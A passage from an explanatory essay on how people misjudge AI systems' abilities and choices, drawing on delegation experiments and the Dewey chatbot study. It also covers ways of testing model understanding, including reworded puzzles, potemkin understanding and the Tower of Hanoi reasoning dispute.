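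Expecting a system to be equally capable across tasks can mislead people as much as projection does. In 2023 Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues coined the phrase "jagged technological frontier" to describe how GPT-4 did well on some tasks and badly on others that seemed similar. They gave the model to management consultants and found that it hurt the consultants' performance on a task beyond that frontier. A consultant who expects the model to be uniformly capable has no reason to check its work on the task where it fails.

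Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call projection a bias. A user who knows little about a system needs a starting point, and human performance is the pattern she knows best. She could instead ignore human difficulty and learn task by task what the system gets right, but that would take longer. How much projection misleads her depends on how closely the system's pattern of performance follows the human one.

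Human psychology is sometimes about as good a guide to a model's behaviour as anything available. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 to forecast how training a model to have one behavioural tendency would affect its other tendencies. When Claude was told to assume the correlations found in human psychology, its forecasts had a correlation of 0.32 with the actual effects. The best alternatives reached 0.34 to 0.35, so all of these correlations are modest. The result is also weak evidence about how well people judge a system's abilities, because the forecaster was a language model and it was predicting tendencies.

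### Handing over twenty problems

Wrong expectations matter when someone decides what to delegate. For another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux built two pools of maths problems. People solved 78% of the easy pool and 23% of the hard pool, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants could assign ten problems from each pool to either people or the AI.

| Easy ten go to | Hard ten go to | Expected correct answers |
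|---|---|---|
| People | AI | 7.8 + 6.6 = 14.4 |
| AI | AI | 6.6 + 6.6 = 13.2 |
| People | People | 7.8 + 2.3 = 10.1 |
| AI | People | 6.6 + 2.3 = 8.9 |

It is best to split the work by type, with the AI taking the hard problems and people keeping the easy ones. But someone who completely projects human difficulty onto the AI can't settle on this split, even with unlimited experience of it. She sees the AI solve far more hard problems than people do and infers that it is more able. Under the Ability Model, a more able solver is better at everything, so she gives it the easy problems too. If she instead decides that the AI is less able, she gives it no problems and sees no further results that could correct her pessimism.

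Before making the final choice, participants practised by delegating 60 problems one at a time and seeing whether their pick succeeded. Some worked with "Morgan", an AI with a human-like logo, whose sample answers appeared as if someone were typing. The others worked with a "black box", described without reference to a person. In the final choice, 34% of those who had used Morgan gave the AI all twenty problems, compared with 15% of those who had used the black box. The best split was chosen by 55% of the Morgan group and 73% of the black box group.

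These percentages come from a sample of 117 people. In an earlier sample of 309, fewer people also handed over everything with the black box, but the best choice was no more common. Dreyfuss and Raux think many of those participants had misjudged which pool was harder for people, so they labelled the pools "grade school" and "high school" for the smaller sample. This fix is plausible, but they made it after seeing the earlier data, so the finding about better choices deserves less confidence than the finding about handing over everything.

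The black-box presentation also lowered people's opinion of the AI in general. The difference in complete handover remained after the researchers adjusted for initial beliefs, but a presentation that lowers expectations risks leading people to give the AI too little. In this experiment, giving the AI everything produces 1.2 fewer correct answers out of twenty than the best split, while giving it nothing produces 4.3 fewer.

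### Silly mistakes and undue distrust

Projection can make people overconfident in a system, but it can also make them reject systems that would serve them well. Dreyfuss and Raux used the parenting website ParentData.org to show this second effect with a real product.

The site's chatbot, Dewey, matches a parent's question to the closest one in a stock of prepared questions and displays the attached answer, which the site's staff have already checked. When it fails, it typically gives sound advice on something the parent didn't ask about. Its measure of closeness differs from a human reader's, so some of the mismatches look absurd. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, Dewey might explain where in the car to install one or discuss brands of baby food.

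The researchers collected five pairs of real exchanges. In each pair, users had asked the same thing and received equally useless answers, but one answer reflected a misreading that a person would be more likely to make. Parents had rated how useful each answer was and, separately, how likely a reasonable person would be to misunderstand the question that way.

In the main experiment, 905 current or expecting parents read three helpful exchanges followed by two failures, which were understandable for one group and strange for the other. Both groups lost confidence in Dewey, but in the strange-failure group the drop in its expected accuracy was 80% larger and the drop in trust was 75% larger. At the end, 39% of the strange-failure group chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the other group. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the strange-failure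 group used Dewey (about 6 people), compared with 3.3% of the other group (about 15). Because so few people used it, the result on actual use is fragile, while the result on link choice is sturdier.

Both groups judged the same chatbot, Dewey, so its accuracy can't explain why their trust differed. Users rated most of Dewey's answers as very useful. A reply about baby food from Dewey shows only that two pieces of text scored as similar, whereas the same reply from a human adviser would suggest confusion or inattention that would affect other answers too.

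People also have reason not to lower their trust mainly after absurd mistakes, because those are the mistakes least likely to fool them. A parent who asks about car seats and gets an answer about baby food sees at once that it is useless and loses only a few seconds. The parent is more likely to act on a wrong answer that sounds sensible.

### Generalizing from one question to another

People carry their impressions of an AI system from one subject to another. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how they do this in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They define the human generalization function, b(x | x′, f), as a person's belief, after seeing model *f*'s answer to question *x′*, that the model will answer question *x* correctly.

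The ask, show and ask again procedure produced 18,972 examples. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard sets of test questions for language models, and ranged from law and moral philosophy to tracking players on a football pitch. The survey did not include the models' names.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change people's beliefs about how it would do on the other. People learn nothing about a model's arithmetic, for example, from seeing it correctly answer a question about a television comedy. When beliefs did change, the changes were fairly regular. The researchers trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text of two questions whether a person would revise her belief. Given one pair that led to a revision and one that didn't, BERT ranked the first as more likely to cause one about 81% of the time, compared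 with 50% for guessing. It also predicted revisions more often after wrong answers (46%) than after right ones (32%), in line with a pattern in the survey responses.

People generalize in regular ways, but their predictions can still be wrong. Participants who saw Meta's Llama-2 70B model calculate an economic quantity correctly became more confident that it would get a basic arithmetic question right, but it answered that question incorrectly. A person who could do the economics would almost certainly have been able to do the arithmetic too.

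### When people choose what to ask

Developers usually report how a model scores on a fixed set of questions. Vafa and colleagues point out that users choose their own, based on where they think the model will succeed. They therefore define human-deployed performance as

Σₓ h(x | f) × t(x, f(x))

Here h(x | f) is the share of a person's questions to model *f* that are question *x*, and t is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A new model can change this sum by answering more questions correctly or by changing which questions people ask.

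Their example compares two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. The less capable model can do nothing else. The more capable one can also do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus, which students learn earlier. A user who tries the less capable model sees its limits and gives it only arithmetic. When she sees the more capable model do multivariable calculus, she concludes that it can do all mathematics and gives it every kind of problem, including the single-variable calculus it gets wrong.

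Suppose she has ten questions of each kind. She gives the plainer model ten questions and it answers all of them correctly, so its human-deployed performance is 100%. She gives the capable model thirty and it answers twenty correctly, so it scores 67%. The capable model does worse on the questions she gives it, even though it is at least as good as the plainer model on every question.

Whether she is worse off depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The capable model gave her ten more correct answers than the plainer one, along with ten wrong ones. She gained by using the capable model if a wrong answer does less harm than a right answer does good, but she probably lost if she was calculating drug doses. Human-deployed performance is an average over the questions people ask, so it leaves out the value of the right answers they miss by not asking.

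Vafa and colleagues built the cost of mistakes into their comparison of eight models. If a model answers correctly, its score on that question is the person's belief *b* that it would. If the model is wrong, the score is α × (1 − b), so a model loses when people trusted it on questions it fails. A large α suits a user who will rely on the model only when she is nearly certain of it. The researchers express α as the confidence she would require, and rescale the totals to lie between 0 and 1. These are the results for three of the eight models:

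| Model | 50% confidence required | 90% | 95% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.393 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.384 | 0.381 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.386 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 is clearly the best of the eight models when mistakes matter little, and it still leads when the user requires 90% confidence. At 99%, it comes last, behind Alpaca, a far weaker model. Vafa and colleagues conclude that large models can induce false confidence, because people see them do impressive things and then expect too much of them on other tasks.

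The reversal in their figures is small. At the 99% setting, almost all the weight falls on questions the model gets wrong, so the score is roughly people's average doubt about those questions. GPT-4's score of 0.379 against Alpaca's 0.392 means that people would doubt GPT-4's wrong answers slightly less. The scores also rely on BERT's estimates of what people would think after a single answer, applied to 500 sampled pairs of questions. Even without these numbers, the calculus example shows that a better model can do worse when people use it, but the figures are too limited to show how often this happens.

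### Predicting a choice instead of a right answer

Many decisions people might delegate to an AI, such as how much to give to charity or how much risk to take with savings, have no single correct answer because they depend on what the person wants. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2026) examines what people expect an AI to choose on a user's behalf.

They separate two errors with two parameters. Suppose that in some decision the AI's choice differs from the average human choice by an amount *b*, its bias. He and colleagues model a person's prediction of the AI's choice as

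ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average human choice) + r × b

The parameter *r* is the share of the AI's bias that people anticipate. At r = 1 they foresee all of it, and at r = 0 they expect the AI to choose like an average person. The parameter ρ measures self-projection, the tendency to predict that a machine will choose as you would. Someone with r = 1 and ρ = 0 predicts the AI correctly.

In January 2025, 300 US participants made nine choices involving gambles, delayed payments, gifts to strangers and strategic games. They then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose for a human user in the same situations, and earned a bonus if their predictions were close to the average choice of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

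In one task, participants could give away any part of 100 tokens to a stranger. They gave 27 on average and predicted that the AI would give 32, but GPT-4o gave 49. Their prediction covered about a fifth of the distance from the human average to the AI's choice, so r was 0.20, the highest value across the study's nine tasks. The lowest was 0.08. Participants were also far off in a prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players chooses whether to cooperate or to profit at the other's expense. They cooperated 57% of the time and expected the AI to cooperate 51% of the time, but GPT-4o cooperated 10% of the time.

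The estimates of ρ ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. In the gift task it was 0.35, so by the fitted line someone who gave away 50 tokens predicted that the AI would give about 40, and someone who gave nothing predicted about 22, although both were predicting the same model's average choice. The more generous participant's prediction was closer only because GPT-4o happened to give a lot.

To check whether participants were just repeating choices they remembered making, He and colleagues asked them to predict the AI's choice in a task they had not faced themselves, a gift of up to 200 tokens. Those who had been generous in the other gift tasks again expected the AI to be more generous. Their choices about gambles did little to predict their answers, which suggests that people project particular traits, such as generosity, onto the system.

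People make the same kind of error about each other. In September 2025, another 300 participants predicted the average choices of other people. Self-projection onto the AI was on average 0.87 times as strong as onto people, though it was stronger in three of the nine tasks. The predictions about people were still much more accurate on average. When participants predict the average person's choices, those who guess too high because of their own tastes offset those who guess too low, and there is no machine bias for them to overlook.

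The researchers found no evidence that experience with AI helped. People who used it at least two days a week projected less by 0.06, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The data are also consistent with a reduction of up to about 0.16, compared with a typical ρ of 0.4. Those who had ever used a text chatbot projected slightly more than those who had not. Experienced users also did not predict GPT-4o's choices more accurately. People may learn little about this from ordinary use, because a user who takes a chatbot's advice on a gamble seldom finds out what it would have advised someone with different tastes.

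### How a better model can harm its user

He and colleagues also show that improving an AI can leave a person worse off if she underestimates its bias. In their model, she must choose a number, and the best number varies from case to case around zero with standard deviation σ. Her loss is the squared distance from the best number. She can choose zero without looking into the case, for an average loss of σ². She can investigate, which takes effort but lets her get the number exactly right. Or she can delegate to an AI that always misses by *b*, for a loss of b². Because she anticipates only a share *r* of the bias, she expects a loss of (r × b)² from delegating.

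Suppose σ = 1, r = 0.5, and investigating is too expensive to be worthwhile. The developer then improves the AI by reducing its bias from 2.1 to 1.9.

| AI's bias | Loss she expects if she delegates | Loss if she chooses zero | What she does | Her actual average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | (0.5 × 2.1)² = 1.10 | 1 | Chooses zero | 1 |
| 1.9 | (0.5 × 1.9)² = 0.90 | 1 | Delegates | 1.9² = 3.61 |

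The AI has improved, but her loss has more than tripled. The old model was bad enough that even she could see it wasn't worth using, while the new one looks just good enough to use. If the developer cuts the bias below 1, delegating will be the right choice and she will gain from it. The harm occurs when the bias is between 1 and 2.

With the values of *r* from the experiment, the harmful range is wider. At *r* = 0.2, she starts delegating as soon as the bias drops below 5, where the true loss is 25. The model assumes that she never learns how much she has lost by delegating. Someone who sees the losses would presumably stop, so the danger is greatest where results come late or not at all, as with retirement savings.

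Self-projection can also leave a user with unusual tastes worse off than one whose tastes are even more unusual. Suppose the AI now chooses perfectly for the average person, but a user's ideal number is 1.5 higher than average because of her tastes. If she delegates, she loses 1.5² = 2.25. With ρ = 0.4, she thinks the AI partly shares her tastes and expects to lose only (0.6 × 1.5)² = 0.81. She would lose 1 by deciding for herself, so she delegates. Another user, whose ideal is 2 higher than average, expects to lose (0.6 × 2)² = 1.44 by delegating, so he decides for himself and loses 1.

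### What carries over to newer models

These experiments tested old models, so their results don't establish how large the gaps are for systems on sale in 2026. Dreyfuss and Raux tested ChatGPT 3.5 as it was in August 2023, and the most capable model that Vafa and colleagues compared was GPT-4. The study by He and colleagues used GPT-4o and had it answer immediately, whereas many later models work through the problem first.

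The size and direction of the gap depend on the model. If a newer system solved all 414 maths problems while people's expectations stayed where they were in 2023, their 65% estimate for the hardest problems would be 35 points too low. Their 90% estimate for the easiest, previously too high, would be 10 points too low. People would be projecting in the same way as before, but all their errors would be under-attribution.

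He and colleagues saw something similar when they compared the same predictions with the choices of three other models. People's guesses were generally closer to smaller models' choices than to larger models' choices. In a few cases, they were closer to the model's choice than to the average human choice. Because the predictions were the same in each comparison, the differences in *r* came entirely from the models.

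There is better reason to expect self-projection to last. He and colleagues estimate ρ by comparing each person's prediction with her own choice, without using the AI's actual choice. As long as people with different tastes predict the same system's answer and lean towards their own, ρ will be above zero, however good the system is. The researchers expect self-projection to persist for this reason. But their participants were predicting a chatbot that knew nothing about its user. A system that has learned someone's tastes will choose more as she does, so some of what counts as self-projection in this experiment would then be correct.

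Projecting human difficulty onto machines falls somewhere between. It is a habit of the person, and experience didn't help in He and colleagues' study, which gives some reason to expect such habits to be stubborn. But it causes errors only where what is hard for people differs from what is hard for machines. There are still signs that the two learn differently. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) found that people could extend a purely formal pattern in language to new cases, whereas language models generalized by similarity of meaning. The experiment didn't measure what users expect, but a user who assumes that a model has picked up a pattern the way she did could be wrong about which new cases it will get right. She can check by writing down her predictions for a dozen new cases before she runs the model.

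## Testing whether the system has the understanding attributed to it

A user can write down a dozen predictions and then run the model to find out how many of its answers are right. Whether a dozen right answers show understanding depends on which of the five senses of the word she means. Some people credit these models with human-like capacities, while others see shallow pattern matching. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces this dispute to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. Some positions in the dispute make predictions that a tester can check, but testing cannot settle the positions that make none.

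### Choosing a standard

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages and tries to tell a machine from a person. Freire and colleagues point out that Turing did not claim that passing would be logically sufficient for thought. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle used his Chinese room thought experiment to argue that passing would not be sufficient.

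Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines sitting in a locked room with baskets of Chinese symbols and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes against the rulebook and passes back the shapes it prescribes. The people outside take his answers for those of a native speaker, but he understands none of it. A computer running a program also only manipulates symbols by rule, so Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. The best-known reply is that the whole system of man, rulebook and symbols understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and still not understand a word.

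Searle's argument concerns whether the symbols mean anything to the system, which involves both its connection to the world and conscious experience. Because Searle stipulates that the system's answers are perfect, no test of answers, such as a tax exam given to a chatbot, can support or refute his argument.

Bender and Koller imagine an octopus that learns to predict messages between stranded people without ever seeing what the messages are about. When a bear chases one of the people, who grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't help because it has no idea what sticks or bears are. The story is an argument about connection to the world, but it also implies that a system trained only on text will fail on such questions, and a tester can put them to a language model. People have written a great deal about bears, so the tester should choose circumstances that nobody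 is likely to have described. Good answers would show that the model copes where the octopus doesn't, but they would not refute Bender and Koller's main claim that meaning is a relation between words and something outside language.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill replied in 2022 that much of a word's meaning comes from its conceptual role, or how it relates to other concepts. Someone can know what a mortgage is from how it relates to loans, houses, interest and default, without anyone pointing to one. On this view, meaning depends on how a model's internal states relate to one another, so facts about its training data or objective can't show that it lacks meaning. The model's answers give partial evidence about those relations. If it defines a mortgage as a loan secured on a house but says that missed payments put only the borrower's credit rating at risk, it has the conceptual role wrong,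 because the borrower could also lose the house. Testing for conceptual role therefore looks much like testing for transfer.

Dennett's standard is even easier to test. His intentional stance means treating a system as if it had beliefs and goals and seeing whether this predicts what it does. Saying that a model "understands subtraction" is justified if this predicts its answers better than a more mundane explanation, such as "it gives whatever answer most often follows similar questions in its training text". The two explanations predict the same answers to familiar problems but can differ on unusual ones, so the unusual ones are more useful for testing. The stance may also predict the same model's answers well in one subject and poorly in another.

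In *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) distinguish two kinds of knowledge. They grant language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by the ability to give mostly true and relevant answers across a wide enough range of tasks. They say people also have worldly knowledge, which relies on an internal model that preserves the causal structure of objects and events. A machine translation system could have much instrumental knowledge but little worldly knowledge, because it can learn how phrases pair up across languages without representing the physical world the languages describe. Yildirim and Paul think a language model might acquire worldly knowledge by degrees, since one good way to predict a text is to use a compact description of what produced it. They concede that believing this happens at scale takes a leap of faith.

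In *LLMs don't know anything*, Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024) deny that language models have even instrumental knowledge. They write that a map doesn't know the way home, and that a language model is likewise a tool people use for their own tasks. They also argue that prediction can't yield causal knowledge. Someone who watches coloured lights on a wall go from green to yellow to red can predict that green comes next without knowing that a traffic light outside produces them.

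The causal argument suggests a test. The tester can describe the lights and ask the system what would happen to the pattern if someone parked a lorry in front of the window, then move on to less familiar set-ups. The argument that models are tools offers no such test, because any success would count as the tool working as its makers intended. That argument also seems weaker for current systems than for the ones Yildirim and Paul discussed. Goddu and colleagues say that real instrumental knowledge comes from seeing how outcomes depend on one's own actions. Developers now train models by trial and error on problems with checkable answers, and many systems run code and read the result. This may be a limited form of what Goddu and colleagues describe, though they could reply that the goals still belong to the developers.

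### Change the wording and keep the problem

The claims that behaviour can settle are that the system answers correctly and that the ability transfers. In a small test, Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4 ten times whether it is easier to balance a ball on a box or a box on a ball, and every time it chose the ball on the box. When they replaced "ball" with "sphere" and "box" with "cube", GPT-4 answered eight times out of ten that balancing the cube on the sphere was easier. A person who pictures the objects gets both questions right or both wrong. Yildirim and Paul suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were given its training text, which works less well for rarer phrases.

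One pair of questions from 2023 is only a demonstration, and it isn't evidence about a model released this year. For a proper test, the tester takes a set of problems the system solves and rewrites each in a dozen ways, changing the names, numbers, setting and order of the facts. Someone checks that each version still needs the same method. The tester runs every version several times, since a model's answers can vary between runs. If accuracy drops, the system's success depended partly on the original wording.

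Testers can also keep the familiar wording of a problem but change a detail so that the answer is different. In the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, travellers must cross a river in a small boat without breaking a rule about who may be left with whom. If the boat is big enough for everybody, the answer is a single trip. A system that still answers with several trips is probably reciting the solution to the original puzzle.

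Lawrence Chan came across both effects while checking a study that used this puzzle with actors and their agents as the travellers. In *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning* (2025), he reports that Claude models seemed to do much better with three pairs of travellers when he called them missionaries and cannibals, or jealous husbands. The final answer was sometimes right even though the reasoning trace had never reached it, which suggests that the model had memorised the solution.

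### Remove the shortcut

In the early 1900s, a horse in Berlin called Clever Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or was out of sight. Pfungst worked out that questioners relaxed slightly when the taps reached the right number, and Hans stopped at that cue. The tests showed that the public had credited Hans with arithmetic he couldn't do and had overlooked his remarkable ability to read people.

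Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues found the same kind of error in image classifiers in 2019. One classifier recognised horses well on a standard test. When they computed which parts of each picture had contributed to the classification, they often found that it relied on a line of text in the corner, a photographer's tag that appeared on about a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection. Removing the tag made the classifier miss the horse, and pasting it onto a picture of a sports car made the classifier classify it as a horse. The standard test could not have exposed this because its pictures came from the same collection and carried the same tags.

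With language models, the most common shortcut is having seen the question before. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) found a sign of this in results from a US school mathematics competition. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, which suggests that the 2025 exam was easier, but models scored lower on it. The 2024 questions had been public for longer and may have been in the training text. Testers can remove this shortcut by using questions written after the model's training data ends, provided that they aren't close copies of old ones.

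### Ask for a definition, then for its use

A teacher who hears a pupil define a haiku correctly usually assumes that he could recognise one. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this assumption is reasonable for pupils but risky for machines. The paper defines an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that labels every relevant example valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is *f\**. People misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, and *F*ₕ is the set of interpretations that people might hold. Someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and a single question about the syllable count will reveal the mistake.

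A keystone is a minimal set of questions *S* that catches every human misunderstanding:

if *f* is in *F*ₕ and *f*(x) = *f\**(x) for every x in *S*, then *f* = *f\**

A person who answers every question on a good exam correctly must have the concept, because the questions rule out every mistaken interpretation that people hold. The same inference holds for a language model if it could misinterpret the concept only in the ways people do, or if the exam would also reveal its other mistakes. But a model might recite the correct syllable count for a haiku and then write middle lines of six, seven or nine syllables. Mancoridis and colleagues use the term "potemkin understanding", after the fake villages of the legend, for cases where a model passes the exam questions (the keystone) but still gets the concept wrong.

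"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tests whether models that can define a concept can also use it. Seven models defined 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy, and 94% of their definitions were correct. For each concept it had defined correctly, a model then had to classify examples, generate new ones under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit. The potemkin rate is the share of these answers that were wrong. Because guessing would get half of the classification questions right, the paper doubles the rate for that task, so that 1 means no better than chance.

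| Task | Potemkin rate | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify examples | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate examples | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit examples | 0.40 | 40% |

Because of the doubling, a rate of 0.55 means the models classified nearly three-quarters of the examples correctly, though it is easy to misread as failure on most of them. Still, they got 40% of generated examples wrong, which is a lot given that their definitions were nearly all correct. In one case GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, wrote a poem that didn't follow it, and then recognised that the words didn't rhyme.

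Mancoridis and colleagues also looked for such failures automatically. A model that has answered a question correctly writes new questions on the same concept, answers them, and grades its own answers in a separate query. If it rejects an answer it meant to be correct, it made a mistake in answering or grading. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a question about two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers. It correctly answered "third cousins" but then disagreed with that answer when grading it. The average failure rate was about 31% of gradings, or 0.62 when scaled in the same way. The researchers call this a lower bound because a model may also accept its own mistakes.

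The study did not measure how often people make the same errors. Mancoridis and colleagues judge from examples that people who understood the concepts would not make them. That is convincing for rhyme schemes, but less so for judging whether a Reddit post shows a psychological bias. A student who can define the sunk cost fallacy may well misjudge some of those posts, and for one of the psychology tasks the researchers themselves relied on the majority view of several experts. Giving the same questions to people who had just defined the concepts correctly would show how much of the 28% or 40% is specific to machines.

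### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In a June 2025 Apple paper that drew newspaper coverage, Shojaee and colleagues claimed that reasoning models, which write a long reasoning trace before answering, collapse on puzzles above a certain size. They gave several such models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, four puzzles whose size they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves *n* disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Accuracy fell as the number of disks increased and was close to zero by about eight or nine disks. Around that point the reasoning traces became shorter, although the models had room to write more. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't help. The researchers concluded that the models fail to develop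 generalizable reasoning beyond a certain complexity.

The clearest fault lay in the river-crossing puzzle. With a boat for three, no solution exists for more than five pairs, yet the original experiments included larger puzzles and counted every answer to them as a failure. Lawsen (2025) pointed this out in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a widely shared comment written mostly by Claude Opus. Lawsen later called the comment a joke full of errors, according to The Decoder. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, stresses this in defending Apple's paper (*Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*). The objection about impossible puzzles is still correct, and Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those sizes. They reply that performance mostly collapses at three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves.

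That reply doesn't hold for every model of the time. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the puzzle, with ten attempts at each. It had little trouble with three pairs and a boat for two. It also solved the puzzle for 100 pairs with a boat for four, which takes nearly 200 crossings. The large case is easy because two pairs can repeatedly row over and one pair can row back without separating any actor from his agent. The model struggled with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of crossings work. The number of travellers is therefore a poor measure of how difficult the puzzle is for people or machines.

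The Tower of Hanoi is harder to judge because one wrong move makes the whole answer wrong, so the chance of failure rises quickly with the number of moves. The figures below are for a hypothetical solver that gets 99% of its moves right.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of a flawless list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

The model's score collapses even though it is just as accurate on each move as before. Shojaee and colleagues tested a related explanation by making DeepSeek-R1 always pick its most probable next token, and its score still collapsed. But this removes only the randomness in choosing tokens. The model can still make errors, because its most probable token can be wrong.

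Each move was less reliable on the larger puzzles, so a constant error rate doesn't fully explain the failures either. With eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40. A solver with a one-in-40 chance of error on each move would fail more than half of the five-disk puzzles, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved nearly all of them.

Critics also blamed the failures on the length of the answer. Chan reran the puzzle and found that from nine disks upwards, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output would state that the task needed too many tokens, give the correct method, and then list wrong moves without working them out. That would explain the shorter traces. But at 10 tokens a move, a list for eight disks takes about 2,500 tokens, and the models had up to 64,000. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this explanation by requesting only a few moves at a time and giving the current position each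 time. Gemini 2.5 Pro still began to fail at around eight disks, so output limits can't be the whole reason.

Lawsen also suggested asking for a program instead of a list of moves. Several models wrote a correct one for 15 disks, though he ran few trials, and the program is a textbook exercise that they could have memorised. Shojaee and colleagues object to letting models use tools, and cite the Chinese room to show that someone can use tools without understanding. But the man in Searle's room has only a rulebook, and by following it by hand he would make every move of the Tower of Hanoi correctly. If the argument works here, it also applies to their own test, because he could pass that without understanding too.

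The Apple results were a good reason in mid-2025 not to trust these models unaided with hundreds of exact steps in a row, but they don't show that the models didn't understand the puzzle. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the 20-disk version, which takes over a million moves, by splitting the work into single steps and having model calls vote on each. Voting corrects occasional errors, but it would not have worked if the model had usually chosen the wrong move.

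### Judging machines too harshly

Linguists separate competence from performance because a person who slips while copying out a long sum still knows how to add. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons of people with machines often ignore this distinction, and he proposed giving both the same constraints. For instance, image classifiers sometimes label a patch of visual static as a familiar object. This seems to show that they see very differently from people, but a classifier has to choose from a fixed list of labels, while people can say "static". When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou made people choose between labels too, they tended to pick the one the machine had chosen.

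Unequal preparation also distorts comparisons between people and models. Earlier studies had found that language models handled sentences with nested clauses worse than people did. Andrew Lampinen noticed in 2022 that the people had received instructions and practice and the models had not. When he gave the models a short prompt with a few examples, the large ones did better than the people had. No such comparison exists in the Tower of Hanoi dispute, but Chan doubts that he could write out 1,023 moves without a mistake, and says he would write a program instead.

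The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the word "anthropofabulation" to mean measuring other minds against an inflated picture of our own. The assumption that anyone who can define a concept will also apply it correctly may be an example. Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two further biases. Testers may overlook that something unrelated to the ability being tested, such as an awkward answer format, is keeping a model from showing what it can do. Testers may also dismiss a method, such as a chess engine's search, as not genuine because people don't work that way.

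Taken too far, these arguments can put any failure down to performance, so that no test would ever count against a system. *critique of some recent philosophy of llms minds*, a forum post, comes close to this position. It calls counting a model's mistakes a methodological dead end, since people err at everything they can do. But the pattern of mistakes is informative, and so is what makes them go away. Anyone who claims that a model has an ability it isn't showing should name the change in conditions that would bring it out, and then make that change. The critics who blamed output limits made such a claim. Requesting a few moves at a time tested it, and it was at best partly right.

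People also tend to decide that a task never needed intelligence once a machine can do it, a habit known as the "AI effect". Changing the standard this way is sometimes fair, as when people learned from chess programs that strong play doesn't require human-like thought. It is unfair when the only new evidence is that the system passed the test. A tester can guard against this by writing down beforehand which results would change her mind, in either direction.

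### Old failures and new models

Most of the failures described here come from models released between 2023 and mid-2025, so they are now useful as a list of things to try. In an afternoon, a tester can take the system her users have and rename the ball and the box, ask it to use a concept it has just defined, or give it an eight-disk puzzle. A model that now passes the familiar questions may still fail new ones, so she should write her own.

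Even models of the same generation differ greatly in how long they can work without a mistake. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured how many steps of looking up a number and adding it to a total each model could do in one go with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, so a result for one of them would have been a poor guide to the others. It also helps to know what kind of mistake a model makes. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the winning strategy for the Tower of Hanoi and has them write out each move and the resulting position, so that researchers can distinguish a bad choice of move from losing track of the disks.

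AI models can now go from very low to high scores on a hard test within months. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small interactive environments that a player has to figure out without instructions. People can solve all of them. By the foundation's figures, the best leading model at release scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard set-up. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the information available to the model. The 37-point difference came from the test conditions, so anyone who saw only the lower score would have underestimated what the model could do with better support.

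Even a score of 99.9% doesn't show how Astra solves the environments. A different method could produce the same score, so a user can't infer from the score alone that Astra works out a new game the way she would. Researchers can look for evidence inside a model, but that evidence also needs controls. In *Position*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) extracted rough map coordinates from an untrained network. They could do this because the network's input already contained a noisy version of the coordinates.

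## Comparing a model's internal reasoning with human reasoning

Finding a fact inside a model doesn't show that the model derived it, so the claim that a model solves problems by human-like steps needs a stricter test.

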